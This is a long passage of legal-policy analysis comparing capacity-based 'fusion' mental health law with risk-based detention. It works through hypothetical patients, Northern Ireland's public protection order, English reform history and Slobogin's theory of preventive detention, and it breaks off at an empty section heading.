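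Mr B raises fewer difficulties. If he attacked his former partner, he would have capacity at the time, at the trial and probably throughout his sentence. He would go to prison, or to hospital if he agreed to therapy, and the extended sentence would apply to him as it does to any other violent man. The expert committee of 1999 expected that most offenders who kept their capacity would be like him. Gledhill reports in *The role of capacity in mental health laws* that the committee thought treatment for this group would nearly always depend on cooperation. It thought courts could test this with a provisional stay in hospital and could still impose a prison sentence if it failed.

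### After an insanity verdict

Now suppose the jury finds Mr A not guilty by reason of insanity. He was treated in custody before trial and has regained capacity by the time of the verdict. He refuses further medication, and the evidence suggests he may attack someone if he relapses. At present, an English court can send him to hospital indefinitely, whether or not he has capacity. Under a fusion law, the court could not make him accept treatment, and it could not imprison him because he has not been convicted of anything.

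A court applying the fusion rule strictly could discharge Mr A or make a supervision order. It could also arrange treatment if he accepted it, or order treatment if he lacked capacity, but neither condition is met. The court would have the same four options for a person unfit to plead, and could also set a period within which he would face a full trial if he recovered. Szmukler's colleagues expected few people to be unfit to plead and yet have capacity to decide about treatment. The model law's drafters also expected cases like Mr A's to be rare, although a defendant may recover in the months between the act and the trial.

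A general law allowing preventive detention of anyone dangerous would cover Mr A, but Szmukler thought that legislatures were unlikely to pass one and that it would probably breach the European Convention on Human Rights.

#### An exceptional hospital order

As an exception, the model law would let doctors treat a person found insane or unfit to plead, despite a capable refusal, if the person had committed acts amounting to a serious offence, a serious mental impairment had contributed significantly to those acts, and an effective treatment was likely to reduce the risk of a recurrence. The draft clause, however, required only that the offence be punishable by imprisonment, which covers much more than serious violence. A tribunal would have to end the order once it was unnecessary or out of proportion to the offence charged.

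In *Authors' reply* (2007), Dawson and Szmukler defended an exception for a small group of serious offenders against the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan's objection that it would discriminate unfairly. The 2010 argument for the exception was partly humane, since prison would be wrong for someone so unwell and impossible without a conviction. The 2020 paper describes such a person as stuck between the criminal justice and health systems, and accepts that this could justify an exceptional order, provided it lasted no longer than the usual sentence for a similar offence.

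However, this exception relies on mental disorder and danger, as existing law does. Unlike a patient who has never been to court, Mr A has been proved to have done something violent. But the verdict also means that he was not to blame for it, so his past act can only be evidence of what he may do next. If such evidence is enough, a supporter of fusion needs to explain why equally strong evidence from elsewhere would not be.

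The drafters did not want to keep the exception permanently. In *Response to the Commentaries*, Szmukler, Daw and Dawson said that English courts could make a supervision order after an insanity verdict but, as they understood it, could do nothing if the person ignored it. The exception could be removed if Parliament created an order that courts could enforce and that did not allow involuntary treatment.

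#### Abolishing the insanity defence

If there were no insanity defence, the court would convict Mr A and could use the route for convicted offenders. Szmukler set out a case for abolishing the defence. Most people with a serious mental illness never commit serious violence, so it may be a fiction that someone who does bears no blame. A court could find that Mr A had a small share of blame and detain him somewhere more suitable than an ordinary prison. It could hold him no longer than the usual sentence, and he could refuse treatment.

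Supporters of abolishing the insanity defence also appeal to the CRPD, arguing that a special defence for people with mental disabilities denies them equal standing before the law. They would replace it with rules about intention and belief that apply to everyone. The American law professor Christopher Slobogin has proposed the fullest version. It is unclear how such rules would work in practice. If a man attacks a stranger because of a delusion that the stranger is about to kill him, a court must decide whether to treat his belief like an ordinary honest mistake. If it does, he may be acquitted, and the authorities would still have to decide what to do with him.

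Sweden abolished its insanity defence, and its experience suggests that doing so may not make limits on detention fairer. Swedish courts can send an offender with a severe mental disorder to a forensic hospital indefinitely, and doctors there can treat him by force. He may stay far longer than another offender would spend in prison. A government committee has proposed bringing back acquittal for people who are not accountable for their acts, combined with protective measures that courts would review every six months, with no overall time limit. Critics have objected to those measures too.

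Szmukler objects mainly on the old moral principle that the law should not punish people for acts they were not responsible for. His version of abolition would also tie punishment closely to the harm done, because there would be so little blame to weigh. Mr A could face a very long detention for an act he barely controlled if his victim died.

#### A supervision order with penalties

Szmukler preferred to keep the insanity verdict and use a supervision order similar to the one for convicted offenders. The court could make this order only if the best available evidence showed a substantial risk of serious harm to others. Mr A would attend reviews, and would have to see a psychiatrist if his illness seemed to be returning. Doctors could treat him without consent only if he lost capacity again and treatment was in his best interests.

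Breaking the order could be a separate crime. English harassment law already lets a court impose a restraining order on someone it has acquitted, and breach carries up to five years in prison. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, examined the moral arguments about this in its 2016 report on unfitness to plead. It concluded that without any penalty for breaking an order, the public would lose confidence in how the courts deal with people who pose a significant risk.

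The order could last no longer than the sentence a comparable offender would have received, unless the risk met the test for an extended sentence. Mr A's earlier acts would count towards that test even if a court had found that he was insane when he committed them. Szmukler's reason was that an extension is based on risk, not blame.

This is the most coherent of the three solutions for a supporter of fusion, because it still lets patients with capacity refuse treatment. But a man whom a jury has found not guilty could go to prison for missing appointments. Punishing him for this is defensible, since he has capacity now and knows what the order requires, but he is under the order only because he was once ill and may be ill again. Other people acquitted of violence do not usually have to see a probation officer for years. The restraining order that Szmukler relied on is narrower, because it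 only requires a person to leave certain people alone.

Also, the order protects other people only if somebody notices a relapse in time. If Mr A became psychotic between monthly reviews, he might attack someone before the next one. And a tribunal that thought him too dangerous to live in the community would still have to let him live there. Readers who find that unacceptable will probably prefer the exceptional hospital order, even if it makes the law less consistent.

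### Gledhill's criticisms

Kris Gledhill, a barrister who taught law at the University of Auckland, commented on the forensic part of the 2010 model law in *The model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation*. Gledhill argued that the model law relied too heavily on prison and the criminal courts to deal with people with capacity who refuse treatment.

Gledhill began with the state's duty to prevent harm. In *Osman v UK*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights requires authorities to act when they know, or ought to know, of an identifiable danger to someone's life, as well as to punish killers. In *Edwards v UK*, it found a breach after a mentally ill prisoner killed his cellmate. Staff had not properly assessed the risk he posed. Gledhill pointed out that the model law's exceptions apply only once someone has committed a criminal act,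 whereas this duty can arise earlier. He suggested that the test for detention should be whether it is necessary to avoid a serious risk to others, regardless of the person's capacity. To avoid discrimination, the law would need to set the same risk threshold for people with a mental disorder as for anyone else it detains preventively.

The cases support a duty on the state to act more strongly than a duty to have a power to detain capable patients. *Osman* requires authorities to take reasonable steps within their existing powers. That duty also applies more clearly to Mr B, who threatens a particular woman, than to Mr A, whose next victim could be anyone. The reply in defence of the model law was the discrimination argument, that the right comparison is with an equally dangerous person who has no disorder.

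Gledhill also objected to where people would be held. In *Aerts v Belgium*, a court had found a man not responsible for an assault because of his mental condition, and he was held for months in a prison psychiatric wing while he waited for a clinic place. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that someone detained because of mental disorder must be in a suitable therapeutic setting. Gledhill asked why it would be less arbitrary to keep a capable refuser in a place that offers no therapy. The ruling is a serious obstacle to holding an acquitted person in prison. It is less of an obstacle to the model law, which would imprison only convicted people, because their detention would rest on the conviction.

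Szmukler and colleagues also rejected the general view behind this objection, that a mentally ill person is better off in hospital even if he prefers prison. They argued that people with capacity are the best judges of their own interests and that clinicians' discretion is a poor substitute. As evidence they cited rates of involuntary admission that varied up to thirtyfold between European countries. That variation shows that practice is inconsistent, but not that the patients in any one country would have been better off in prison.

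Gledhill's most practical criticism was that prosecutors would have to charge more defendants who have capacity but are unwell, and somewhat less to blame because of it. In England and Wales, prosecutors can drop a case if prosecution is not in the public interest, and a place in hospital is one possible reason. They would have less reason to do so if hospitals could no longer detain these defendants. Mr A would not have been affected on the day of the assault, because he was psychotic and probably lacked capacity, so the police could still have taken him to hospital. But someone with the same illness who was a little less unwell could get a criminal record because of a capacity-only law intended to reduce discrimination.

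He also doubted that legislators would accept the proposal, and Scotland's experience supports him. Since 2005 a Scottish tribunal has been able to impose long-term civil treatment only if mental disorder significantly impairs the patient's decisions about treatment. The Scottish Parliament left that condition out of the orders that criminal courts make. Ministers explained that the alternative for an offender might be prison, and that they wanted to give more weight to his need for care than to his willingness to accept it. They also did not want to exclude offenders who wanted treatment. The model law meets that last concern, because a capable offender who consents may go to hospital, but it does not meet the ministers' wish to treat those who refuse.

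### Northern Ireland's public protection order

Northern Ireland's legislature, which came closest to enacting fusion, chose a different compromise. Part 10 of the *Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016* creates the public protection order, which lets a court detain an offender in a hospital or a designated care home because he is dangerous, even if he has capacity. The order does not change the law on treatment, so staff must still respect a capable refusal.

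A court can make the order after convicting someone of an offence punishable by imprisonment, except one with a fixed sentence, such as murder. At least two doctors must give evidence, one of them in person, and the court must be satisfied that:

- the offender's mind or brain is impaired or disturbed in how it works;
- the place where he will stay can give him suitable care or treatment;
- any course other than detention would create a risk of serious physical or psychological harm to other people, linked to the impairment;
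- detention is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is.

The court must also consider this the most suitable way of dealing with the case, after looking at the offence, the offender's history and the alternatives, which include orders that restrict violent or sexual offenders in the community. The court can add restrictions on discharge, for a set period or without limit, if they are necessary to protect the public from serious harm. It cannot pass a prison sentence for the same offence.

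The order has no maximum length. The patient can apply to a tribunal within six months and then once a year. The tribunal must discharge him unless he still has an impairment, his release would create a risk of serious harm linked to it, and continued detention is proportionate. If he is under restrictions, the discharge may be conditional. Szmukler objects that this respects his rule about treatment but not his rule about time. An offender could be held for far longer than a comparable prisoner, and the authorities could not treat the condition that was keeping him there. Szmukler, Daw and Dawson had already rejected laws that split detention from treatment in this way.

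Campbell and Rix (2018), in *Fusion legislation and forensic psychiatry*, pointed out that patients who respond quickly to treatment may create the opposite problem. Suppose Mr A receives a public protection order instead of his five-year sentence, recovers after eight months and refuses his tablets. If the tribunal decides that his mind is no longer impaired, it must release him, and he has no sentence to finish. If it decides that schizophrenia in remission is still an impairment, it could keep him in hospital for years without treatment. The seriousness of the assault would not determine the outcome. A judge who wanted a sentence in reserve could instead use a hospital direction, which sends an offender to hospital first and allows a return to prison if no effective treatment is possible.

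Mr B could also receive a public protection order. Northern Ireland's older law excludes personality disorder, but the new one does not. The new law also covers psychological harm, so stalking or threatening a former partner might be enough if he were convicted of an imprisonable offence. He could then refuse therapy for as long as the order lasted. Campbell and Rix expected "concerning refusals of treatment" and cited a study of a large forensic hospital in which only 24% of patients with mental illness lacked capacity to consent to treatment.

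After an insanity verdict or a finding of unfitness, the court must choose between a public protection order, with or without restrictions, a supervision and assessment order, and an absolute discharge. If the charge was murder, it must make a public protection order with restrictions that have no time limit. Mr A, acquitted as insane after a serious assault, could therefore go to hospital despite having capacity, if the tests of impairment and risk were met. He could not have been held there under Szmukler's scheme.

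The supervision and assessment order looks more like what Szmukler wanted. It lasts between six months and three years, and the person must keep in touch with a social worker or probation officer and attend medical assessments, but need not accept treatment. Szmukler would make a breach punishable, whereas in Northern Ireland the court can cancel the order and choose again from the original options, including detention in hospital. Someone who misses appointments could therefore be detained indefinitely without having committed a new crime.

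None of this is yet in use. In May 2026 the UK government's legislation website still listed section 167 of the *Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016*, which creates the public protection order, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. According to the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Mental Capacity Act*, the first phase began in 2019 and covers research, deprivation of liberty, and patients' money and valuables. The department's *Mental Capacity Act legislation* explains that the Mental Health Order of 1986 remains in place alongside the Act. Courts therefore still make hospital orders under the older, risk-based law, and no one knows how often a capable patient under a public protection order would refuse treatment, or how long a tribunal would keep him. The department consulted in 2025 on a new code of practice for the 1986 Order, which suggests that it expects the Order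 to stay in use for some time. In COPNI's *Consultation on a revised Code of Practice* (2025), the Commissioner for Older People urged the department to move towards bringing the whole of the 2016 Act into force.

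## The case for detaining a capable person when the risk is serious

A court in Northern Ireland could make a public protection order only after someone had committed an imprisonable act. Many people think this is too late when a person with capacity is already plainly dangerous. A legislature can let the state act earlier in two ways. It can make capacity the general rule and add a risk exception, as Norway has done since 2017, or it can keep a risk-based law, under which doctors may take account of a capable person's refusal but can override it. In England and Wales, an expert committee recommended a risk exception in 1999, but governments of both main parties have kept the risk-based law.

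### The Richardson Committee's test

The expert committee of 1999, chaired by the law professor Genevra Richardson, wanted the same principles to govern treatment for mental and physical illness wherever possible. That aim favoured a capacity-only law, but the committee did not recommend one because it agreed with most of the people it consulted that a serious enough risk to the public could outweigh a capable person's refusal.

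The Department of Health's *Report of the Expert Committee* (1999) proposed that a tribunal should approve any compulsion lasting more than 28 days. For every patient, the tribunal would have to find that:

- the mental disorder was serious enough to need care and treatment supervised by specialist mental health services;
- the proposed care was the least restrictive and invasive option that was safe and effective;
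- the care was in the patient's best interests.

If the patient lacked capacity, the tribunal could then approve compulsion that was necessary for the patient's health or safety, to protect others from serious harm, or to protect the patient from serious exploitation. It could approve compulsion of a patient with capacity only if there was a "substantial risk of serious harm" to the patient's health or safety, or to the safety of other people, if the patient remained untreated, and if the proposed care included "positive clinical measures" likely to improve the patient's mental condition or stop it getting worse.

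The committee could not agree on the words about harm to the patient, so it printed them in bold. Politicians who wanted to respect autonomy consistently could delete them, which would leave danger to others as the only ground for overriding a capable patient's refusal.

The committee required clinical benefit because it thought a health statute could override a patient's autonomy only if an effective treatment was available. Otherwise, staff would have to do things they might consider unethical. The committee had seen problems with the "treatability" test in the 1983 Act. Some doctors could use it to exclude patients whom drugs did not help, while others could read it so broadly that simply holding someone in a therapeutic setting counted as treatment. The committee intended "positive clinical measures" to include psychological therapy and exclude mere containment, but admitted that the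 wording was not ideal.

The committee expected most people covered by the exception to have a personality disorder, since it believed that most mentally ill patients who were dangerous enough to qualify would lack capacity. Mr B would therefore be a typical case. If his threats created a substantial risk of serious harm, the tribunal could approve an order of up to six months, provided that therapy was likely to help him. But the committee accepted that if he kept refusing to take part, his doctors and the tribunal might eventually conclude that nothing was likely to improve his condition, and would then have to release him.

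Mr A, by contrast, easily meets the clinical condition, because an antipsychotic would probably keep him well. The doubt is about his risk. The committee described a similar patient, a man with schizophrenia who had improved on medication and wanted to stop taking it. He knew he might deteriorate and had asked a friend to contact the mental health services if he did. The committee thought he would have capacity, and it expected some recovered patients to pose too little risk for compulsion. But its example did not mention violence. A tribunal that gave weight to Mr A's assault might find a substantial risk of serious harm if he remained untreated, even though he was well on the day of the hearing. The exception could then lead to compulsion for Mr A, who has threatened nobody and understands his illness, and release for a man who is still threatening his former partner.

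If Mr A stopped his tablets and began to relapse, the committee would not have made his doctors wait for obvious psychosis. It thought a patient with a clear history of relapse and of responding to treatment should count as lacking capacity once the signs returned. Under this broad view of incapacity, the risk exception would have been needed less often.

The committee also left politicians to decide whether hospitals should be able to treat a capable patient by force as well as detain him. The people it consulted were divided on this.

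### The government's refusal of a capacity criterion

Ministers published draft bills in 2002 and 2004 that kept risk as the basis of compulsion. A committee of both Houses of Parliament examined the second draft and recommended in March 2005 that compulsion should require "significantly impaired decision-making", a condition similar to Scotland's. According to Szmukler, the Royal College of Psychiatrists, the British Psychological Society and the charity Mind also supported some kind of capacity criterion. The government refused, and the Mental Health Act 2007 amended the 1983 Act without adding one.

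The main reason for allowing the detention of a capable person was that someone may be very ill or dangerous and still be able to make decisions. Szmukler quotes the government as saying in July 2005 that it was "not safe to assume" a link between the severity of a condition and the person's ability to make decisions. In March 2007 the health minister Rosie Winterton warned that if no one could show that a patient's judgement was impaired, the patient could not be detained, "however much they, and others, are at risk without it".

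This accurately describes a strict capacity-only law, but it is not an objection to the Richardson Committee's test, which would have let a tribunal compel a dangerous patient with capacity. If ministers had kept the words in bold, the test would also have covered a capable patient who was a danger only to himself.

The UK Government's *Government response to the report of the Joint Committee* (2005) also argued that society could reasonably expect the law to protect it, as far as possible, from seriously disordered patients who might harm others. It cited an inquiry's finding that people who were mentally ill at the time committed about 75 of the roughly 500 homicides each year (about 15%), and said that some of these were preventable. But the figure includes people who lacked capacity, whom doctors could have treated under either kind of law, so it does not show how many deaths a capacity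 criterion would have caused.

Ministers believed that compulsion was in patients' own interests, partly because stigma would never end while the public thought that people with a mental disorder were a risk. But a special detention law for one group could at least as plausibly increase stigma, by encouraging the public to think that the group is dangerous. Ministers also complained that the joint committee had heard mainly from professionals and service users, and relatively little from the general public or those responsible for protecting it. They still gave capacity some role, since the bill would have let patients with capacity refuse electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure.

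### The 2018 Review and the Mental Health Act 2025

The 2018 Independent Review of the Mental Health Act, chaired by the psychiatrist Simon Wessely, was more sympathetic to fusion. According to Szmukler, it considered fusion the most promising direction but set several tests that a fusion law would have to pass first. One was whether the law could take proper account of the "public interest", particularly the risk of harm to others. The Review had "considerable reservations" about whether the standard of best interests could do this, and thought that necessity and proportionality would probably work better.

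The Review's doubt also applies to dangerous patients who lack capacity. The best interests test easily covers a man who would be distressed to learn that he had hurt his mother, but it is harder to apply to one who endangers strangers and would not regret hurting them. Szmukler replies that violence goes against most people's settled values, so preventing it is in their interests too. In his view, a man whose settled values favour violence probably has capacity, which would make him a matter for the criminal law.

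If the standard were necessity and proportionality, a tribunal would ask whether compulsion was needed to prevent the harm and was not too severe a response to it. Detaining a capable person could meet both tests, so a fusion law that passed the Review's test in this way would probably need a risk exception.

The UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* keeps risk as the basis for detention. A hospital may admit a patient for assessment if the disorder warrants it, if serious harm may otherwise come to the health or safety of the patient or another person, and if the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm mean the patient ought to be detained. For longer detention, treatment must be necessary on the same grounds, be impossible to provide without detention, and have a reasonable prospect of relieving the disorder or stopping it from getting worse. Capacity is not among the criteria. They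 were not in force when the Act became law, and Camden Council advises its staff not to expect substantial changes before 2027.

Capacity has more influence on treatment than on detention. Except in an emergency, doctors will need a "compelling reason" and the written agreement of an independent doctor to give a capable detained patient a drug the patient has refused. A reason is compelling if no suitable alternative is available or the patient has refused every alternative. Mr A could therefore use the Act to get an antipsychotic with side effects he could tolerate, but not to avoid antipsychotics altogether.

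Another joint committee, which examined a draft of this legislation, recommended moving gradually towards fusion. In the meantime, it wanted the code of practice to require a better justification for using the Act on a patient who had capacity and refused. In its *Government response to the Joint Committee on the draft Mental Health Bill* (2024), the UK Government promised to update the code but did not commit to that change. It agreed to keep fusion under review, and the next government agreed to do the same in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative scrutiny* (2025).

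### Arguments for overriding a capable refusal

Supporters of a risk exception and supporters of risk-based law share many arguments. The most general comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Capacity bears only on whether the state may act for a person's own good. The state can therefore have a good reason to restrain Mr B even if he is fully capable of refusing therapy.

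Supporters of the strict rule can accept all of this, but they object that the principle applies to everyone who is likely to cause harm, whereas mental health law applies it to only one group. Mill thought it legitimate to put a man who had been convicted of committing violence while drunk under a special legal restriction, and to punish him if he got drunk again. But Mill required a conviction first, and he did not suggest locking the man up in advance. The harm principle therefore shows that capacity is no bar to detaining Mr B, but it does not show that the state may detain him before he commits an offence.

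A second argument rests on the state's duty to protect life, which Gledhill drew from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot him and his father, killing the father. The court limited the duty to real and immediate risks to an identified person's life.

Critics of capacity-only law argue that a legislature should not give up a power that might be needed in such a case. But the court in *Osman* found no breach and said that the police must respect a suspect's rights, including the right to liberty. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher and did not think he was mentally ill, so a broader power to detain psychiatric patients might not have saved the father. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people "of unsound mind", but does not require them to detain every such person who is dangerous.

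In Mr B's case the police could meet this duty by arresting him. The argument is more persuasive when ordinary powers are unlikely to work. Suppose a patient is becoming unwell, believes that his brother is plotting against him, and has armed himself at home. If an assessor finds that he still has capacity and he has not yet committed an offence, the police may be able to do little more than calm the situation. A narrow emergency power like the High Court order in Ireland's Act of 2026 is designed for such a patient.

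One could also argue that the state should treat dangerous patients differently from other dangerous people because treatment can make them less likely to harm others. There is some evidence for this. In a Swedish study of more than 80,000 people, which Seena Fazel and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2014, the rate of violent crime was 45% lower when patients were taking antipsychotics than when the same people were not. The study did not test compulsory treatment, however. Patients may also stop taking the drugs when other things in their lives are going wrong, which would exaggerate the drugs' effect.

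The usual reply is again that no one detains the violent drinker for treatment that might help him. English law does not count dependence on alcohol or drugs as a mental disorder. Mr A is easier to treat than a drinker because he can have a long-acting injection every month, but this does not separate people with a mental disorder from people without one. Mr B has a disorder, and like the drinker he can benefit from treatment only if he cooperates. A law that relied on this argument would have to release Mr B.

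Early care may also be better for the patient than a later prosecution. If Mr A relapses and attacks someone again, he could spend years in a secure hospital after an insanity verdict and have to live with what he did. A few weeks of unwanted treatment seems minor by comparison. Winterton and her colleagues argue mainly from the benefit to patients, and many families of people with psychosis would agree.

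Supporters of the strict rule reply that a person with capacity is entitled to make this judgement for himself. The comparison with a few weeks of treatment is also misleading, because Mr A is well now and no one knows when he will relapse. Preventing a relapse could mean years of compulsory medication. If he does relapse and loses capacity, doctors can treat him early under a capacity-only law too. The argument is stronger for patients who are already ill and might need only a short admission, like the man who suspects his brother. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends heavily on how many such patients there are and how accurately doctors can identify them.

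### Appelbaum's criticism of fusion

Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, wrote a commentary published alongside *A model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation* in 2010. He found the idea of equal treatment attractive but doubted that any legislature would adopt it, because Americans had tried something similar several times.

In 1952 the US National Institute of Mental Health drafted a model statute that allowed commitment (compulsory admission) for either danger or incapacity. In 1975 the Harvard professor Alan Stone proposed that hospitals should commit a dangerous person only if illness had impaired his ability to accept treatment. A few years later the psychiatrist Loren Roth suggested limiting commitment for incapacity to 12 weeks but allowing patients who were a danger to others to be held indefinitely, even if they had capacity. The Richardson Committee's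 risk exception was similar but had a fixed time limit. Few states adopted any of these ideas. A handful had statutes that appeared to require some loss of capacity, but Appelbaum's impression was that officials there usually inferred it from the patient's refusal to go into hospital.

Appelbaum thought that politicians feared the public reaction if a hospital turned away a dangerous patient who had capacity and the patient then attacked someone. Studies suggesting that a capacity test would exclude few of the dangerous patients who could otherwise be detained had done little to reassure them. He did not think this fear was entirely irrational. In his view, society might need a way to detain people who seemed about to cause harm, and might accept some inconsistency in how the law treats mental and physical illness in return.

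Appelbaum also rejected the claim that fairness requires fusion. He argued that fairness means treating people alike if they are in similar situations, and that psychiatric patients are not in the same situation as medical patients. The public has some reason to worry about violence by psychiatric patients, and if treatment reduces the risk, there may be good reason to single them out from other dangerous people. Psychiatry also has a history of abuse that calls for closer supervision. He thought the drafters had conceded this difference, since they allowed forced treatment of some capable people after an insanity verdict and required a second opinion for prolonged psychiatric medication.

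Appelbaum also objected to the model law's effect on patients who are not dangerous. General hospitals often restrain confused elderly patients who pull out their drips, usually with their families' agreement. Under the model law, such a patient could need a second examination after 24 hours and a tribunal application within days. He feared that any single statute would either burden general medicine with these procedures or leave psychiatric patients with too little protection.

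The drafters accepted part of this criticism. They proposed lighter procedures and suggested that hospitals could give routine care, such as intravenous fluids, under a general authority. They rejected the point about violence, replying that only a small minority of people with a mental illness are dangerous, so danger cannot distinguish psychiatric patients as a class from everyone else.

This answers Appelbaum's general claim about psychiatric patients, but not his narrower suggestion that treatment can make some dangerous patients safer. His political prediction has held up less well, since New Zealand has now passed a law without a risk exception for civil patients. But that law does not take effect until 2028, and its supporters have not yet had to defend it after a killing by someone it required a hospital to release.

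### Whether a risk exception can stay narrow

The Richardson Committee tried to limit its exception with the words "substantial", "serious" and "likely", and by giving the decision to a tribunal. It also wanted guidance on the evidence of risk, and perhaps a standard form for assessing it. The three words leave room for judgement, and the people applying them are under more pressure to detain than to release, because a killing by a released patient may lead to an inquiry and headlines, while nobody will find out if a detained patient would never have hurt anyone.

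England's experience with similar wording is not reassuring. In a 2000 white paper, the UK Government partly blamed a "narrow interpretation" of the treatability test for the shortcomings of arrangements for dangerous people with severe personality disorder. The trade journal HSJ (2005) reported that ministers had refused to limit detention for the protection of others to cases of "significant risk of serious harm". The 2007 Act then replaced the treatability test with a requirement that appropriate treatment be available, so doctors no longer had to show that it was likely to work. The 2025 Act restores a requirement that treatment have a reasonable prospect of success.

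The 2025 Act also shows how hard it is to require that harm be imminent. An earlier draft would have made doctors consider "how soon" the harm might occur. Baroness Merron, the health minister, told the House of Lords in November 2024 that the government had removed those words so that no one would think harm had to be imminent, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 26 contributions to the Mental Health Act 2025 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*. She wanted to protect early intervention, which is also a main reason for having a power to detain people because of risk.

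These changes were all to a risk-based law. An exception to a capacity rule might be easier to control, because a tribunal would have to find that the patient had capacity before using it, and officials could then count the cases. A strict capacity rule can also loosen in practice, as Appelbaum's account of the American states suggests. The Richardson Committee heard a related warning that if doctors could not override capable refusals by patients who harm themselves, they would start to interpret incapacity very broadly. A risk exception might therefore protect the capacity test, because doctors worried about violence could say so openly instead of finding that a patient could not decide.

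An exception would probably stay narrowest if it covered only danger to others, required an immediate threat and a court's approval, and expired after a short time. The Irish clause on treatment comes close to this. But such an exception would not cover Mr A while he is well, and he is the patient whom treatment is most likely to make safe. To cover him, a legislature would have to drop the requirement of an immediate threat and let a tribunal rely on his history. The exception would then also cover other people who were once violent when ill and have since recovered, for as long as doctors thought they might relapse.

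## The case for preventive detention that ignores illness

Even the narrowest risk exception applies only to people with a mental disorder, so it does not answer the complaint about the violent drinker. Some lawyers would remove mental disorder from the test. They argue that predicted danger justifies detaining either anyone who poses it or no one.

Szmukler uses this argument mainly to expose a double standard and does not campaign for a general law on dangerousness. But Christopher Slobogin, the American law professor who would abolish the insanity defence, thinks the state may sometimes detain people for what they are likely to do, and he has tried to write rules for this that apply to everyone. In *Rethinking Legally Relevant Mental Disorder*, he suggested that the law consider dropping mental disorder as a separate criterion, because the phrase means almost nothing, and say more precisely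 what justifies intervention.

Equal treatment alone does not favour either man's position, and a general law would take liberty from many people who cannot now be preventively detained. Its supporters therefore need another reason. Slobogin's reason is that the criminal law cannot protect anyone from a person whom punishment does not deter.

### Slobogin's scheme

In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), Slobogin considered four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that detention is punishment in disguise, that it breaks the principle of legality (which requires clear rules about when officials may interfere with someone), and that it dehumanises people. He concluded that none justified a complete ban, but he would limit the power strictly. He set out general limits in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) and applied his approach to mental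 disability in *Eliminating mental disability as a legal criterion in deprivation of liberty cases* (2015), which Szmukler summarises.

Under the 2015 scheme, the state could detain someone outside the criminal process only if the person posed a significant risk of unjustifiable serious bodily harm to another. It would also have to prove that the person:

- believes that the harm is not a crime, as some people with serious mental illness and some enemy combatants do;
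- is powerless to prevent it, like someone with a contagious disease or someone who acts without conscious control; or
- is willing to cause it even if punishment, death or serious injury to himself is highly likely, like some terrorists.

Slobogin developed this idea from American cases about sex offenders. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that allowed the state to detain a man after he had served his sentence for child molestation. His lawyers had argued that he was not seriously mentally ill. The court indicated that danger alone was not enough and that the person must also have great difficulty controlling his behaviour. It repeated this in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) but never clearly explained why. Slobogin's explanation is that criminal punishment has little effect on such people, so the state needs another way to protect the public from them.

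Others, including the law professor Stephen Morse, think the state may detain people preventively only if they are not responsible for their actions. Slobogin replies that this cannot explain quarantine or the detention of enemy soldiers, since infected people and soldiers may be fully able to make decisions. He also thinks the view is incomplete, because it explains why the person's objection carries less weight but not why the state needs a separate power.

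He rejects the claim that undeterrable people still deserve respect for their autonomy, arguing that they either lack it or have shown a characteristic willingness to use it to do wrong. Defenders of the strict capacity-only rule would object that someone who has only threatened violence has not yet used his autonomy in that way.

#### What the state would have to prove

The 2011 article is more specific about evidence than Szmukler's summary. Slobogin would require the state to show, before detaining anyone, that the person has committed a crime or has done something that creates an imminent risk of one. An accurate prediction is not enough. He gives the example of a psychopath who belongs to a gang that defends its territory. Officials might be almost certain that this man will be violent soon, but they could not detain him for his personality and his friends. Otherwise the state could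 interfere with people because of their age, poverty or illness, which they may be unable to change.

The risk must also be in proportion to the loss of liberty. American police may stop someone in the street for about 20 minutes on "reasonable suspicion", which Slobogin puts at 20% to 30% certainty. He reasons from this that confinement should require a probability of perhaps 50%, and that the longer the state holds someone, the more likely and more serious the harm it should have to show. The state must use the least drastic measure that will work and, if the person is willing, provide treatment that would shorten the detention. Courts must review each case regularly.

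Slobogin would generally make the state prove risk with statistical instruments, which use known risk factors to estimate how often people with similar scores reoffend. The detained person could respond with a psychiatrist's opinion, but the state could use one only in reply, because Slobogin thinks judges and juries give such opinions too much weight. If no suitable instrument existed, the state could rely on previous antisocial behaviour.

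#### Mr A and Mr B

None of the three descriptions fits Mr A today. He knows that assault is a crime, he can reduce the risk by taking his tablets, and he does not want to go to prison. If he relapsed and became convinced that a stranger was about to kill him, he might think attacking the man was lawful self-defence. The state could then detain him if it could also prove the required risk and conduct. A capacity-only law might let doctors act sooner, once he had lost capacity. Slobogin's general power of preventive detention would therefore do little to close the gap that worries critics of capacity-only law.

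Under a disability-neutral law, Mr B's diagnosis would make no difference. He knows that hurting his former partner would be a crime and can choose not to do it, so the state would normally have to leave him to the criminal courts. But if he said he meant to kill her and then himself, and a court believed him, he would count as someone whom neither prison nor death deters. The state could then detain him if it could show that he was likely enough to act, and it could do the same to a man with no disorder who made the same threats.

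If a court convicted Mr B of making threats, Szmukler would cap his detention at the usual sentence. Slobogin instead favours indeterminate sentences, in which the legislature sets a broad range and experts in preventing reoffending periodically decide, within that range, whether to release the offender. Everyone convicted of a violent crime would face the same system, but it could keep Mr B in custody for longer than his offence deserved.

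It is difficult to recognise someone whom punishment cannot deter, because any repeat offender has already shown that the threat of punishment failed to stop him at least once. Slobogin warned that a loose test would cover ordinary repeat offenders, and approved of a Minnesota ruling that required "an utter lack of power" to control sexual impulses. Yet in 2011 he thought the category might include extreme psychopaths and people with severe addictions, which is broader than that ruling suggests. A legislature that adopted the idea would face pressure to read it broadly, especially after a killing by someone the state had released.

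#### Replacing the insanity defence

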